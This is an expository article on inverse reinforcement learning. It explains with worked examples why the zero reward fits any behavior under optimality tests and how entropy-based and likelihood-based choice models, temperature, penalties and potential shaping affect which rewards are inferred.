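# How entropy and likelihood models rule out the zero reward, and how the assumed temperature sets the size of the inferred reward

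## Why does the zero reward explain any behavior?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. An analyst watches a person drive, a mouse run a maze or a shopper click through a website, and looks for a reward function that would explain the behavior as an attempt to collect a high total reward. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each situation or outcome. In a survey of the field, Arora and Doshi (2018) describe the aim as modeling another agent's preferences without having to write its reward function by hand. The person or system being watched is called the demonstrator.

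*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) traces the idea behind inverse reinforcement learning to a 1964 paper by Kalman, who started from a rule for controlling a physical system and asked which function that rule optimizes. Economists have long studied a related problem called preference elicitation. Most machine learning researchers now use the version from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000).

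A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behavior, because if nothing matters to the demonstrator, every action is as good as any other. Many current methods avoid this problem by assuming that people choose with some randomness and pick better options more often. The analyst must then specify how random the choices are, and that assumption helps determine the size of the inferred reward.

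### The test that zero always passes

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the agent can be), a set of actions, and probabilities that say which state follows when the agent takes a given action in a given state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions in each state. Given a reward R(s) for each state, the value of a policy from a starting state is the discounted total that it earns on average:

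$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t)\right]$$

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward R and looks for an optimal policy, while the inverse problem starts with an observed policy and looks for R. The natural test of a candidate R is whether the observed policy is optimal for it.

If R(s) = 0 for every s, every term of the sum is zero, so $V^{\pi}(s) = 0$ for every policy and every state. Every policy is therefore optimal, including the observed one. This holds in any environment, whatever the demonstrator did.

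Ng and Russell's exact condition for optimality makes the same point in algebra. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it: π is optimal for R exactly when, for every action a,

$$(P_{\pi} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{\pi})^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here $P_{\pi}$ is the table of transition probabilities under the policy, $P_a$ is the table for an agent that always takes action a, and $(I - \gamma P_{\pi})^{-1}R$ is the list of values $V^{\pi}$. The condition means that the policy's next step leads to states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action leads to. This gives one linear inequality for each state and action. When R = 0, every inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0, which holds for any policy.

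A constant reward has the same problem as the zero reward. If every state has reward c, every state has value c/(1 − γ), so moving from one to another gains nothing. Below, "trivial reward" means the zero reward or any other reward that implies the same behavior.

For some behavior, only trivial rewards fit. Suppose a demonstrator moves back and forth between two rooms but could have stayed in either. Each move is optimal only if the room entered is worth at least as much as the room left, so the rooms must have equal value and therefore equal rewards. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats such cases geometrically, as a search for a plane through the origin with all the points that encode the inequalities on one side. It lists one regime with no nonzero solution. But a constant reward is nonzero and, by the calculation above, always fits,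 so that regime is best read as one where only trivial rewards fit.

More data of the same kind does not rule out the zero reward. Amin and Singh consider an analyst who can observe the demonstrator in any number of environments, changing the walls of the maze each time. Each environment adds inequalities that rule out wrong rewards. Amin and Singh show that if the analyst can design the transitions freely, a small (logarithmic) number of experiments recovers the reward as fully as theory allows. But the zero reward satisfies every inequality in every environment.

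Amin and Singh also show why no better algorithm could fix this. An agent with zero reward may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent with real preferences. An algorithm guaranteed to report zero whenever the true reward is zero would therefore be wrong about the agent with preferences. Amin and Singh instead require the algorithm to recover the reward only when it is not constant, and let it output anything when it is. This convention seems fair, since an analyst who studies a demonstrator presumably thinks the demonstrator wants something, but no observation supports it.

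*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) studies how to carry an expert's behavior over to new environments or constraints. The zero reward gives no guidance in a new environment, because every plan is optimal there too. Many nonzero rewards also fit the data, and they can favor different plans in the new setting, but each still ranks some plans above others.

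### Zero costs in inverse optimization

Operations researchers met the same solution in a field called inverse optimization, which starts from decisions and works back to the costs that would make them best. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, survey it. In the linear case an agent picks x, say a set of shipping quantities, to minimize a total cost $\theta^{\top}x$ over the feasible options. A cost vector θ explains an observed decision $\hat{x}$ if

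$$\theta^{\top}\hat{x} \le \theta^{\top}x \quad \text{for every feasible } x$$

and θ = 0 turns this into 0 ≤ 0.

One might hope that the trouble comes from demanding a perfect fit. Real decisions are noisy, and much of the literature that Chan and colleagues cover replaces the strict condition with a loss, a number that measures how badly a candidate θ fits. A popular one is the extra cost of the observed decision over the cheapest available:

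$$\ell(\theta) = \theta^{\top}\hat{x} - \min_{x}\, \theta^{\top}x$$

At θ = 0 the loss is exactly zero, the lowest it can go. When mistakes in the data give every serious candidate a positive loss, the zero reward has a lower loss than any of them.

### Ruling it out by hand

One remedy is to exclude the zero vector from the set of candidates, as Chan and colleagues do for some of their results. Excluding that single point is not always enough, because halving θ also halves the loss above. A search that is not allowed to return zero can therefore still keep shrinking θ toward it indefinitely.

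The more common remedy is to fix the size of the reward, either by requiring the entries of R to have a norm (an overall length) of 1 or by some other rule. For an agent that always optimizes, this loses no generality, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal. Amin and Singh compare it to counting in dollars or in cents. Their own rule shifts and rescales a reward until its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, so (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). No constant reward can satisfy that rule, since its lowest and highest values are equal, so they treat it as a separate case. A norm condition alone is weaker because it allows a reward of the same positive amount in every state, which explains any behavior just as the zero reward does.

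Another way to exclude the zero reward is to use a margin. Ng and Russell used the term degeneracy for the problem that many rewards fit the same behavior, and suggested picking the reward that best separates the observed policy from worse ones. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (2024) gives a simple version, which maximizes the gap in expected reward between the expert and a deliberately poor policy, such as one that picks actions uniformly at random. This gap is zero under the zero reward and positive under any reward on which the expert does better than the poor policy. In the paper's experiments, a small number of poor trajectories (recorded runs of states and actions) was enough to recover a non-degenerate reward.

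But the gap doubles when the reward doubles, so maximizing it needs a brake. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list two for Ng and Russell's method: a cap on the reward, and a penalty on its size that favors rewards with few nonzero entries. It is worth seeing what these do together. Suppose the analyst maximizes

$$\text{gap}(R) - c\,\|R\|_1 \quad \text{subject to } |R(s)| \le R_{\max}$$

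where $\|R\|_1$ adds up the absolute rewards and c is the weight on the penalty. Both terms double when R doubles. If some reward has a gap larger than its penalty, then scaling it up always helps, and the best answer sits against the cap. If no reward does, the best answer is zero again. So a heavy enough penalty brings back the very solution that the margin was there to remove, and a light one returns a reward whose size is whatever the analyst typed in for $R_{\max}$.

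### Replacing optimality with probability

The alternative is to change the test. Instead of asking whether the behavior is optimal for R, the analyst asks how probable it would be if the demonstrator had reward R. That calls for a model of how people choose, and the standard one is the softmax rule. Faced with options 1 to n, the demonstrator picks option i with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta R(i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\beta R(j)}}$$

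Better options get more probability, and worse ones keep some. The number β, called the inverse temperature, controls how sharply the probabilities favor the best option. At β = 0 every exponential equals 1 and the choice is purely random. As β grows, the demonstrator comes closer to never making a mistake. With two options whose rewards differ by 1, the better one gets about 73% of the choices at β = 1 and over 99% at β = 5. An agent that follows this rule is Boltzmann-rational, after the physicist whose formula for particles in a warm gas has the same shape. (Usage is untidy: some papers call β itself the temperature, or the rationality coefficient.)

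When choices unfold over time, the same rule can apply to whole trajectories. Scobee and Sastry use a version from Ziebart and colleagues. If actions have deterministic effects, this version makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of β times its total reward. Scobee and Sastry then drop β from their notation because the reward can absorb it. This omission matters a good deal when the size of the reward is in question.

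Ziebart and colleagues reached this formula through entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

An even split between two options has entropy log 2, about 0.69. A 90–10 split has about 0.33, and a certain choice has zero. A maximum-entropy model selects the most random behavior that matches the demonstrator on chosen features, such as average speed or distance from obstacles. The softmax form follows from that requirement. It also describes an agent that maximizes expected reward plus 1/β times entropy, and so places some value on varying its choices. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with observing in 1998 that the inverse problem is ill-posed even with perfect information about optimal behavior. They fully characterize the rewards that lead to a given policy in a given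 environment when the agent's objective includes an entropy term.

A choice model lets the analyst score any candidate reward by its likelihood, the probability that the model with that reward assigns to the data. For independent choices $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it is a product:

$$L(R) = \prod_{k=1}^{N} P(x_k \mid R)$$

The analyst can take the reward with the highest likelihood or, as Ramachandran and Amir do, combine the likelihood with prior knowledge to get a probability for every possible reward. Either way, the zero reward now predicts random choice, so purposeful behavior in the data can be evidence against it.

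Often the data are comparisons: a person looks at two items and says which is better. AIhub describes one such method, which learns a reward from people's judgments of paired video clips of an agent's behavior. The usual model here is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference of their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

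The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability and gives one half when the difference is zero. It is the same as the softmax rule for two options with β set to 1, since dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by $e^{R(A)}$ gives the logistic function.

### One hundred choices

The calculations below use the example of a demonstrator, such as a commuter with two routes to work, who chooses between A and B 100 times, picking A 80 times and B 20 times. The options and the demonstrator's tastes stay the same throughout, and each choice is independent of the last. The analyst sees only the choices.

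*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a policy that mixes its actions as optimal only if every action it might take is optimal. The commuter chose route A 80 times and route B 20 times. If A is worth more than B, the 20 choices of B were mistakes, and if B is worth more, the 80 choices of A were. The commuter's policy is therefore optimal only if R(A) = R(B), which makes the trivial reward the only acceptable explanation under this test.

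Under the softmax rule the probability of choosing A, and the likelihood of the whole record in the order it happened, are

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (R(A) - R(B))}}, \qquad L = p^{80}(1-p)^{20}$$

The unknowns are R(A), R(B) and β, and the analyst has two counts with which to pin them down.

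## Why do entropy and likelihood models reject the zero reward?

Suppose the commuter does not care which route they take, so that R(A) = R(B) = 0. The softmax rule then gives each route a probability of one half, whatever β is. The probability of the whole record is $(1/2)^{100}$, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Numbers this small are awkward, so analysts work with logarithms:

$$\log L(0) = 100 \log \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -69.3$$

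A reward that puts A above B does better. The likelihood $p^{80}(1-p)^{20}$ peaks when p equals the observed share of A, which is 0.8, and there

$$\log L = 80 \log 0.8 + 20 \log 0.2 \approx -50.0$$

The two log-likelihoods differ by 19.27, so the record is about 2.3 × 10⁸ times as probable under the best-fitting reward as under the zero reward. The best-fitting reward satisfies β(R(A) − R(B)) = log 4, or about 1.39.

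The calculation extends to any number of options. Suppose the zero reward implies a uniform choice among |A| options. For each decision, take minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the option chosen, and call the average of these numbers the loss. Under the zero reward the loss is log|A|. A perfect fit predicts exactly the observed shares $\hat{p}$, and its loss is the entropy of those shares, $H(\hat{p})$. The zero reward is therefore worse by

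$$\log|A| - H(\hat{p})$$

per decision. This gap is never negative, and it is zero only if the demonstrator chose every option equally often. For the commuter it is 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193 per trip. If the commuter had taken A on 55 trips out of 100, it would be only 0.005. With many states, the analyst works out the gap in each state and averages, giving more weight to the states that the demonstrator visited more often.

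This inference assumes that an indifferent person chooses each option with equal probability. A commuter who has no preference but usually takes A out of habit would leave the same 80–20 record, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that they prefer A. Amin and Singh point out that an agent with zero reward may behave in any way, but the softmax rule excludes habits like this one by assumption.

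### From matched features to the exponential form

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived the softmax form rather than assuming it. They wanted to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and had over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 of them. They described each path ζ through the road network by a list $f_\zeta$ of 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. They assumed that a driver's reward for a path is a weighted sum of these counts, $\theta^{\top} f_\zeta$, so the zero reward is θ = 0.

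Their starting point was a 2004 result by Abbeel and Ng. If the reward is linear in the features, a learner whose average feature counts equal the demonstrator's earns as much reward as the demonstrator does, whatever the true weights are. The learner can therefore look for a probability distribution P over paths such that

$$\sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta)\, f_\zeta = \tilde{f}$$

where $\tilde{f}$ is the average of the counts in the demonstrations.

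Feature matching alone doesn't rule out the zero reward. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) describe the usual problem as finding weights whose optimal policy matches the demonstrator's feature counts, and note that an all-zero reward is still a solution.

Usually many distributions match the features. Suppose a driver has four routes, two of which use the highway, and highway use is the only feature. If the driver takes the highway 80% of the time, the probabilities of the two highway routes under P must add up to 80%. They could be 70% and 10%, but nothing in the data supports favoring one highway route over the other. Ziebart and colleagues pick the distribution with the highest entropy, which here gives 40% to each highway route and 10% to each of the others.

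To find that distribution in general, maximize the entropy of P subject to the matching condition and the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. The standard method adds each condition to the objective with a multiplier, θ for the features and μ for the sum:

$$-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta) + \theta^{\top}\Big(\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f_\zeta - \tilde{f}\Big) + \mu\Big(\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) - 1\Big)$$

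At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) is zero:

$$-\log P(\zeta) - 1 + \theta^{\top} f_\zeta + \mu = 0$$

Solving for P(ζ) gives $e^{\theta^{\top} f_\zeta}$ times a constant, and the constant has to make the probabilities sum to 1:

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\theta^{\top} f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta^{\top} f_{\zeta'}}$$

This is the softmax rule over whole paths, with β absorbed into θ. The multipliers have become the reward weights.

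A multiplier measures how much its condition lowers the model's entropy, and it is zero when the condition doesn't lower it at all. So θ = 0 is the solution when the most random distribution over paths already has the demonstrator's feature counts. The zero reward fitted every demonstrator under the optimality test, but here it fits only those who look random on the chosen features.

### The gradient at zero

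Maximizing entropy under these conditions gives the same weights as maximizing the likelihood of the demonstrated paths. The average log-likelihood per path is

$$\ell(\theta) = \theta^{\top}\tilde{f} - \log Z(\theta)$$

The derivative of log Z(θ) is the average of the feature counts under the model, so

$$\nabla \ell(\theta) = \tilde{f} - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}[f]$$

For linear rewards, zero is the best fit exactly when the demonstrator's average feature counts equal those of the zero-reward policy. The gradient of the log-likelihood at θ = 0 is the demonstrated feature counts minus the counts of the zero-reward policy. If any feature differs, a small change to its weight raises the likelihood, so zero isn't the best fit. If all of them agree, the gradient is zero, and θ = 0 is a maximum because the log-likelihood is concave (its second derivative is minus the covariance of the features).

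For the commuter, the single feature is 1 for route A and 0 for route B. It averages 0.8 in the demonstrations and 0.5 under the zero reward. The gradient at zero reward is the difference, 0.3 per trip or 30 for the whole record, so the fitted weight on A rises from zero until the model also predicts A 80% of the time.

The condition compares only averages, so even a very predictable demonstrator can meet it. Take three roads with speed limits of 30, 50 and 70, and a driver who always picks the 50 road. If speed is the only feature, the driver's average is 50, and so is the average of someone choosing at random. The best reward that is linear in speed is therefore zero, which closes none of the gap of log 3, about 1.1 per decision. Adding the square of the speed as a feature fixes this. The driver's average is then 2,500 against 2,767 for random choice, and the fitted reward favors the middle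 road.

The analyst also has to calculate the model's average correctly, because an error could make the zero reward look wrong when it fits, or seem to fit when it doesn't. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the published algorithms only approximate the gradient when actions have random effects. In their experiments, an exact algorithm recovered rewards better.

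### Softmax over optimal values

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), start from a choice rule for single actions instead of a distribution over paths. Write $Q^{*}(s,a;R)$ for the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The demonstrator chooses a with probability

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^{*}(s,a;R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^{*}(s,a';R)}}$$

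Ramachandran and Amir write α for β and describe it as the analyst's confidence that the expert picks good actions. They multiply this likelihood by a prior (the probability of each reward before seeing any data) to get a posterior. Under the zero reward, every $Q^{*}$ is 0, so every action has probability 1/|A| in every state, and the gap is log|A| minus the entropy.

The denominator, known as the normalizer or partition function, is essential here. In logarithms, each observed choice adds

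$$\beta Q^{*}(s,a;R) - \log \sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^{*}(s,a';R)}$$

to the score of R. A reward scores well by making the chosen action better than the alternatives. Making everything better raises both terms by the same amount and gains nothing, which is why a constant reward scores no higher than zero.

Ramachandran and Amir's formula for the posterior treats the normalizer as a constant, so it scores a reward by the prior times the exponential of β times the summed $Q^{*}$ of the observed choices. But the normalizer depends on R, so it doesn't cancel when two rewards are compared. Apply the shortened formula to the commuter with β = 1 and a uniform prior on rewards between −1 and 1. The score is $e^{80R(A) + 20R(B)}$, which is highest at the trivial reward where both routes get 1. The posterior mean, which Ramachandran and Amir advise using, is hardly better. It is about 0.99 for A and 0.95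 for B, which predicts route A on 51% of trips. With the normalizer restored, the likelihood again peaks where R(A) − R(B) is 1.39, which predicts route A on 80% of trips.

Ramachandran and Amir still report good results. They simulated agents that had learned imperfectly, in random environments of 10 to 1,000 states, and their estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. But these tests compare two whole methods, so they don't show how much leaving out the normalizer would worsen the estimates.

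Leaving it out can also lead an analyst to the wrong goal. In Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, an agent watches one demonstration and infers which state the demonstrator was trying to reach. The probability of a goal g after seeing a trajectory τ is

$$p(g \mid \tau) \propto p(g)\, \exp\Big(\sum_t r_g(s_t,a_t) - \log Z_g\Big)$$

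where $r_g$ is the reward for pursuing g. The term $Z_g$ corrects for how easily trajectories earn that reward. Someone walking to an office passes through the lobby, but so do most people in the building, whatever they came for. Walking through it is therefore weak evidence of wanting to be there.

Wantlin and colleagues state a lemma that an earlier method, which omits the normalizer $Z_g$, misidentifies the demonstrator in at least one environment. Their own method also imitated experts better in simulated control tasks, but this is weaker evidence about the normalizer. When they gave both methods the last state of the demonstration as a clue to the goal, the earlier method still did far worse, which suggests that much of its trouble comes from how it learns to act.

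### When zero survives

A demonstrator who chooses at random will meet the gradient condition on average, but rarely exactly. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives exactly 50 heads only about 8% of the time. If the commuter's record were 53–47, the best fit would have β(R(A) − R(B)) = 0.12, and the record would be only 1.2 times as probable under that fit as under the zero reward. The record is always at least as probable under the best fit as under the zero reward, because the zero reward is one of the candidates, so a ratio slightly above 1 is no reason to think that the demonstrator has a preference.

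Small samples make real preferences hard to detect. Four trips by A and one by B show the same 80% share as the full record, but the likelihood ratio against the zero reward is only 2.6. A commuter who takes A 80% of the time has a 32% chance of taking each route once in the first two trips, and the zero reward fits that record perfectly.

With few demonstrations, an analyst can also reject the zero reward for bad reasons. Shah and colleagues infer forbidden states along with rewards. Forbidding a state that no demonstrator visited removes paths from the normalizer but no observed paths, so it can only raise the likelihood, even if every reward is zero. Their algorithm stops adding forbidden states once the gain in likelihood becomes small. On a 6 × 6 grid with 20 demonstrations, it correctly marked the water tiles as forbidden, but also marked several ordinary tiles that no demonstrator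 happened to cross.

An analyst can also keep the zero reward by favoring it in advance, commonly with an L1 penalty, which subtracts c|θ| from the log-likelihood. At zero, the commuter's log-likelihood rises with a slope of 30, and the penalty grows with a slope of c. If c is 30 or more, the penalty grows at least as fast as the log-likelihood. Because the log-likelihood is concave, this remains true further from zero, so the inferred reward is exactly zero despite a likelihood ratio of 230 million.

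Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Dudík and Schapire that helps to judge whether a penalty of 30 is ever reasonable. The result is that an L1 penalty is equivalent to letting the model miss the observed feature counts by a set amount. Over 100 trips, a penalty of 30 lets the predicted share of A miss the observed share by 0.3, enough to take it from 80% down to 50%. The standard error of that share is about 0.04, so this penalty allows for an error of more than seven standard errors. A penalty of 8 allows for two, and gives a predicted share of 72% and a fitted difference of 0.94 instead of 1.39. The algorithm that Ziebart and colleagues used on the taxi data had an L1-type effect.

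Priors centered on zero have a similar effect. Ramachandran and Amir suggest them for environments where most states have negligible reward. Their Laplace prior gives a reward r a probability density proportional to $e^{-|r|/2\sigma}$, which amounts to an L1 penalty of 1/(2σ). For the commuter with β = 1, zero is then the most probable reward if σ is 1/60 or less. A Gaussian prior pulls the estimate toward zero without fixing it there, because its penalty is flat at zero. With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 0.1 on the difference between the two rewards, the most probable difference is 0.24 and the predicted share for A is 56%. More data weaken the effect of any fixed prior. With 1,000 trips and the same 80–20 split, the L1 penalty would have to reach 300 to hold the estimate at zero.

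### Stop or continue

Under the softmax over optimal values, the zero reward always predicts an even split between actions. With the same reward, the maximum-entropy model spreads probability evenly over whole paths, which can make the split between actions uneven.

Suppose a person can stop or continue. Stopping ends the episode. Continuing leads to one more choice, left or right, and then the episode ends. If every reward is zero, the two models predict the following:

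| Path | Maximum entropy | Softmax over optimal values |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Continue, then left | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Continue, then right | 1/3 | 1/4 |

In the maximum-entropy model, the three paths have equal reward and are therefore equally likely, so the person stops with probability 1/3. Under the softmax rule, the person first chooses between stopping and continuing. Both have value 0, so the person stops with probability 1/2 and chooses between left and right only if they continue.

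We can also get the figure of 1/3 by assuming that the agent values reward plus entropy. With β = 1, stopping is worth 0 and continuing is worth log 2, the entropy of an even choice between left and right, so the probability of stopping is 1/(1 + 2). The agent has no preference among the outcomes but is still more likely to continue, because it values having more ways to vary its behavior.

Now suppose an analyst watches someone who stops half the time and, after continuing, goes left and right equally often. With the softmax over optimal values, the zero reward fits perfectly and the analyst concludes that this person is indifferent. With the maximum-entropy model, the zero reward predicts too little stopping. Let d be the reward for stopping minus the total reward for either way of continuing. The probability of stopping is

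$$P(\text{stop}) = \frac{e^{d}}{e^{d} + 2}$$

and it equals 1/2 when d = log 2, or about 0.69. The analyst concludes that the person likes stopping. If the person stopped a third of the time, the conclusions would be different again: indifference under maximum entropy, and a preference of 0.69 for continuing under the softmax over optimal values.

The disagreement does not fade with more data. When the zero reward predicts probabilities q that aren't uniform, its expected loss relative to a perfect fit is

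$$\sum_i \hat{p}_i \log \frac{\hat{p}_i}{q_i}$$

For the person who stops half the time, the log likelihood ratio against the zero reward grows by about 0.059 per episode on average under maximum entropy, so the likelihood ratio reaches about 360 after 100 episodes. Under the other model, the ratio stays at 1 however many episodes the analyst observes.

Which model is better depends on how people decide. The softmax over optimal values more closely fits someone who first decides whether to stay and only later what to do, while maximum entropy more closely fits someone who compares three complete plans. Ziebart and colleagues prefer to compare whole paths. In their example, which has the same structure, two of three equally good routes share a first turn. They object that an action-by-action model can give equally good plans different probabilities, or make the best plan less likely than a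 worse one.

The maximum-entropy model also fit Ziebart and colleagues' taxi data somewhat better than the action-by-action model did. Its most likely routes overlapped with 78.8% of the distance that drivers actually covered, against 77.3% for the action-by-action model. The average log-probability of a driven path was −6.85 against −7.91, so a typical path was almost three times as probable under maximum entropy. But to save computing time, Ziebart and colleagues restricted their model to a fixed class of reasonably good paths, so its simulated drivers would have avoided absurd detours even with zero reward.

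Snoswell and colleagues put the model in a form that makes the role of this starting point plain. They choose the distribution closest to a reference distribution q among those that match the demonstrated features, and the result is

$$P(\tau) \propto q(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)}$$

With zero reward, the exponential is 1 and the model returns the reference distribution q. In the maximum-entropy model, q contains only the environment's transition probabilities. A related method, relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, also includes a baseline policy in q. If that policy picks actions uniformly, the predicted probability of stopping under zero reward is one half, and a person who stops that often is modeled as indifferent.

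Snoswell and colleagues observe that, given a uniform baseline, the two methods agree if all trajectories have the same length and every state offers the same number of actions. Whether these conditions hold depends a good deal on how the analyst sets up the problem. Suppose the analyst has stopping lead to a waiting state with two interchangeable actions, "wait" and "keep waiting". There are now four paths of equal length, and two of them begin with stopping, so the maximum-entropy model with zero reward stops half the time.

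Chance events can distort the result too. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the episode ends or the person gets to choose between left and right. Each of the three paths has q = 1/2, since the person's own choice adds no factor. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives each path a probability of 1/3, so with zero reward the formula predicts that the episode ends after a third of the tosses. An analyst who sees it end after half of them would infer that the person wants it to end, though the person has no control over the coin. Later models based on causal entropy avoid this by maximizing the randomness of the person's actions only, which keeps the predicted chance of the coin ending the episode at 1/2.

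## Which other uninformative rewards still fit the data?

The commuter's record is about 230 million times as probable under the best-fitting reward as under the zero reward. The same ratio counts against a large family of rewards that lead to the same behavior as the zero reward, including some that look like strong preferences. But other rewards make the record just as probable as the best-fitting one does, and an analyst would learn little more from some of them than from the record itself.

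### Rewards that behave like zero

Let the reward depend on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. Potential shaping takes any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and changes the reward R to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose a person can move between a kitchen and a study or stay in either. Set γ = 0.9, and let Φ be 0 in the kitchen and 10 in the study. Shaping the zero reward then gives:

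| Move | Reward |
|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen | 0 |
| Kitchen to study | 9 |
| Stay in the study | −1 |
| Study to kitchen | −10 |

These rewards give the person no reason to prefer one plan over another, although an analyst who saw only the numbers might think that the person badly wants to enter the study. Entering and staying forever earns 9 − (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 9 − 9 = 0. Entering and going straight back earns 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, and never entering also earns 0. If the person starts in the study, every plan earns −10.

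This happens for any Φ, because each potential enters the discounted total once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the starting term remains:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

A constant reward c is the special case in which Φ equals −c/(1 − γ) everywhere. It is no longer uninformative if the demonstrator can end the episode, because a reward of 1 per step then favors longer episodes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires Φ to be zero in states where an episode ends.

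When an action has random outcomes, their rewards can also change without affecting behavior, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. If an action leads to sun or rain with equal probability, a reward of 10 for sun and −10 for rain averages zero, and so does a reward of zero for both. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution.

### What a policy reveals about the reward

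Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the softmax probabilities stay the same.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a given environment and a given β, two rewards lead to the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The same holds for the maximum causal entropy model.

The converse takes only a few steps. If two rewards give the same softmax probabilities, their action values can differ only by some amount g(s) that is the same for every action in a state. The values of the states then differ by g(s) too. Since the expected reward of an action is its value minus the discounted value of what follows, the expected rewards differ by

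$$g(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[g(s')]$$

which is a shaping term with Φ = −g.

The commuter makes a single choice per trip, so shaping adds the same number to the rewards of both routes. Rewards of (100, 100) fit the record as badly as (0, 0), and with β = 1, rewards of (101.39, 100) fit it as well as (1.39, 0). The likelihood therefore rules out all the trivial rewards together, but does not distinguish between the best-fitting ones.

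This ambiguity is harmless if the analyst only wants to use the reward where the demonstrations took place. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that all rewards in such a class rank all policies in the same order, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same.

Comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations. Suppose an indifferent person compares a clip of someone entering the study with a clip of someone staying in the kitchen. Under the zero reward, the person chooses each clip half the time. Under the shaped reward in the table, with β = 1, they choose the first clip over 99.9% of the time. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons between trajectory fragments of every length, including single steps and empty fragments, fix the reward of every possible transition. This result holds only if the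 noise has the exact softmax form and raters count only the steps shown. A rater who gives credit for what might happen later in the study is no longer comparing rewards alone. If all fragments have the same length, comparisons also can't distinguish a constant reward from the zero reward.

### A reward that restates the policy

Cao and colleagues give a formula for every reward that explains a given policy. Write λ = 1/β for the weight that their demonstrator puts on entropy. If the analyst knows λ and the policy π gives every action some probability, the rewards that lead to π are exactly those of the form

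$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

Here T gives the transition probabilities and v can be any function of state. Whichever v the analyst picks, it is the demonstrator's value function under f.

Counting free numbers makes the result plausible. With 20 states and 5 actions, a reward has 100 entries. The policy has only 80 independent probabilities, because the five in each state sum to 1. The remaining 20 numbers are the values v(s), one for each state.

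Setting v = 0 leaves f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s), the log-policy reward. To check that it works, suppose that every future state has value zero. The value of the current state is then

$$V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_a e^{f(s,a)/\lambda} = \lambda \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = \lambda \log 1 = 0$$

which agrees with the supposition. The agent chooses action a with probability $e^{f(s,a)/\lambda}$, and this is π(a|s). For the commuter with λ = 1, the log-policy reward is −0.22 for route A and −1.61 for route B. The difference is 1.39, as before, and the predicted share of A is 80%.

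The fit is perfect, but only because the reward copies the policy. If an agent with this reward followed some other policy π′, its reward plus entropy bonus in each state would average

$$-\lambda \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi'(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

This is zero when π′ = π and negative otherwise, so the log-policy reward penalizes departures from the observed behavior, regardless of that behavior's purpose.

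### Moving the bakery

Suppose the commuter usually takes route A because it passes a bakery. They reach the bakery one step after choosing the route, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1.54 at the bakery has a discounted value of 1.39 at home. All other rewards are zero and λ = 1, so the commuter takes A 80% of the time.

The bakery then moves to route B. The bakery reward now predicts route B on 80% of trips, while the log-policy reward still predicts route A on 80%, because it depends only on which route is chosen, not on where it leads. The original record gives no reason to favor either prediction.

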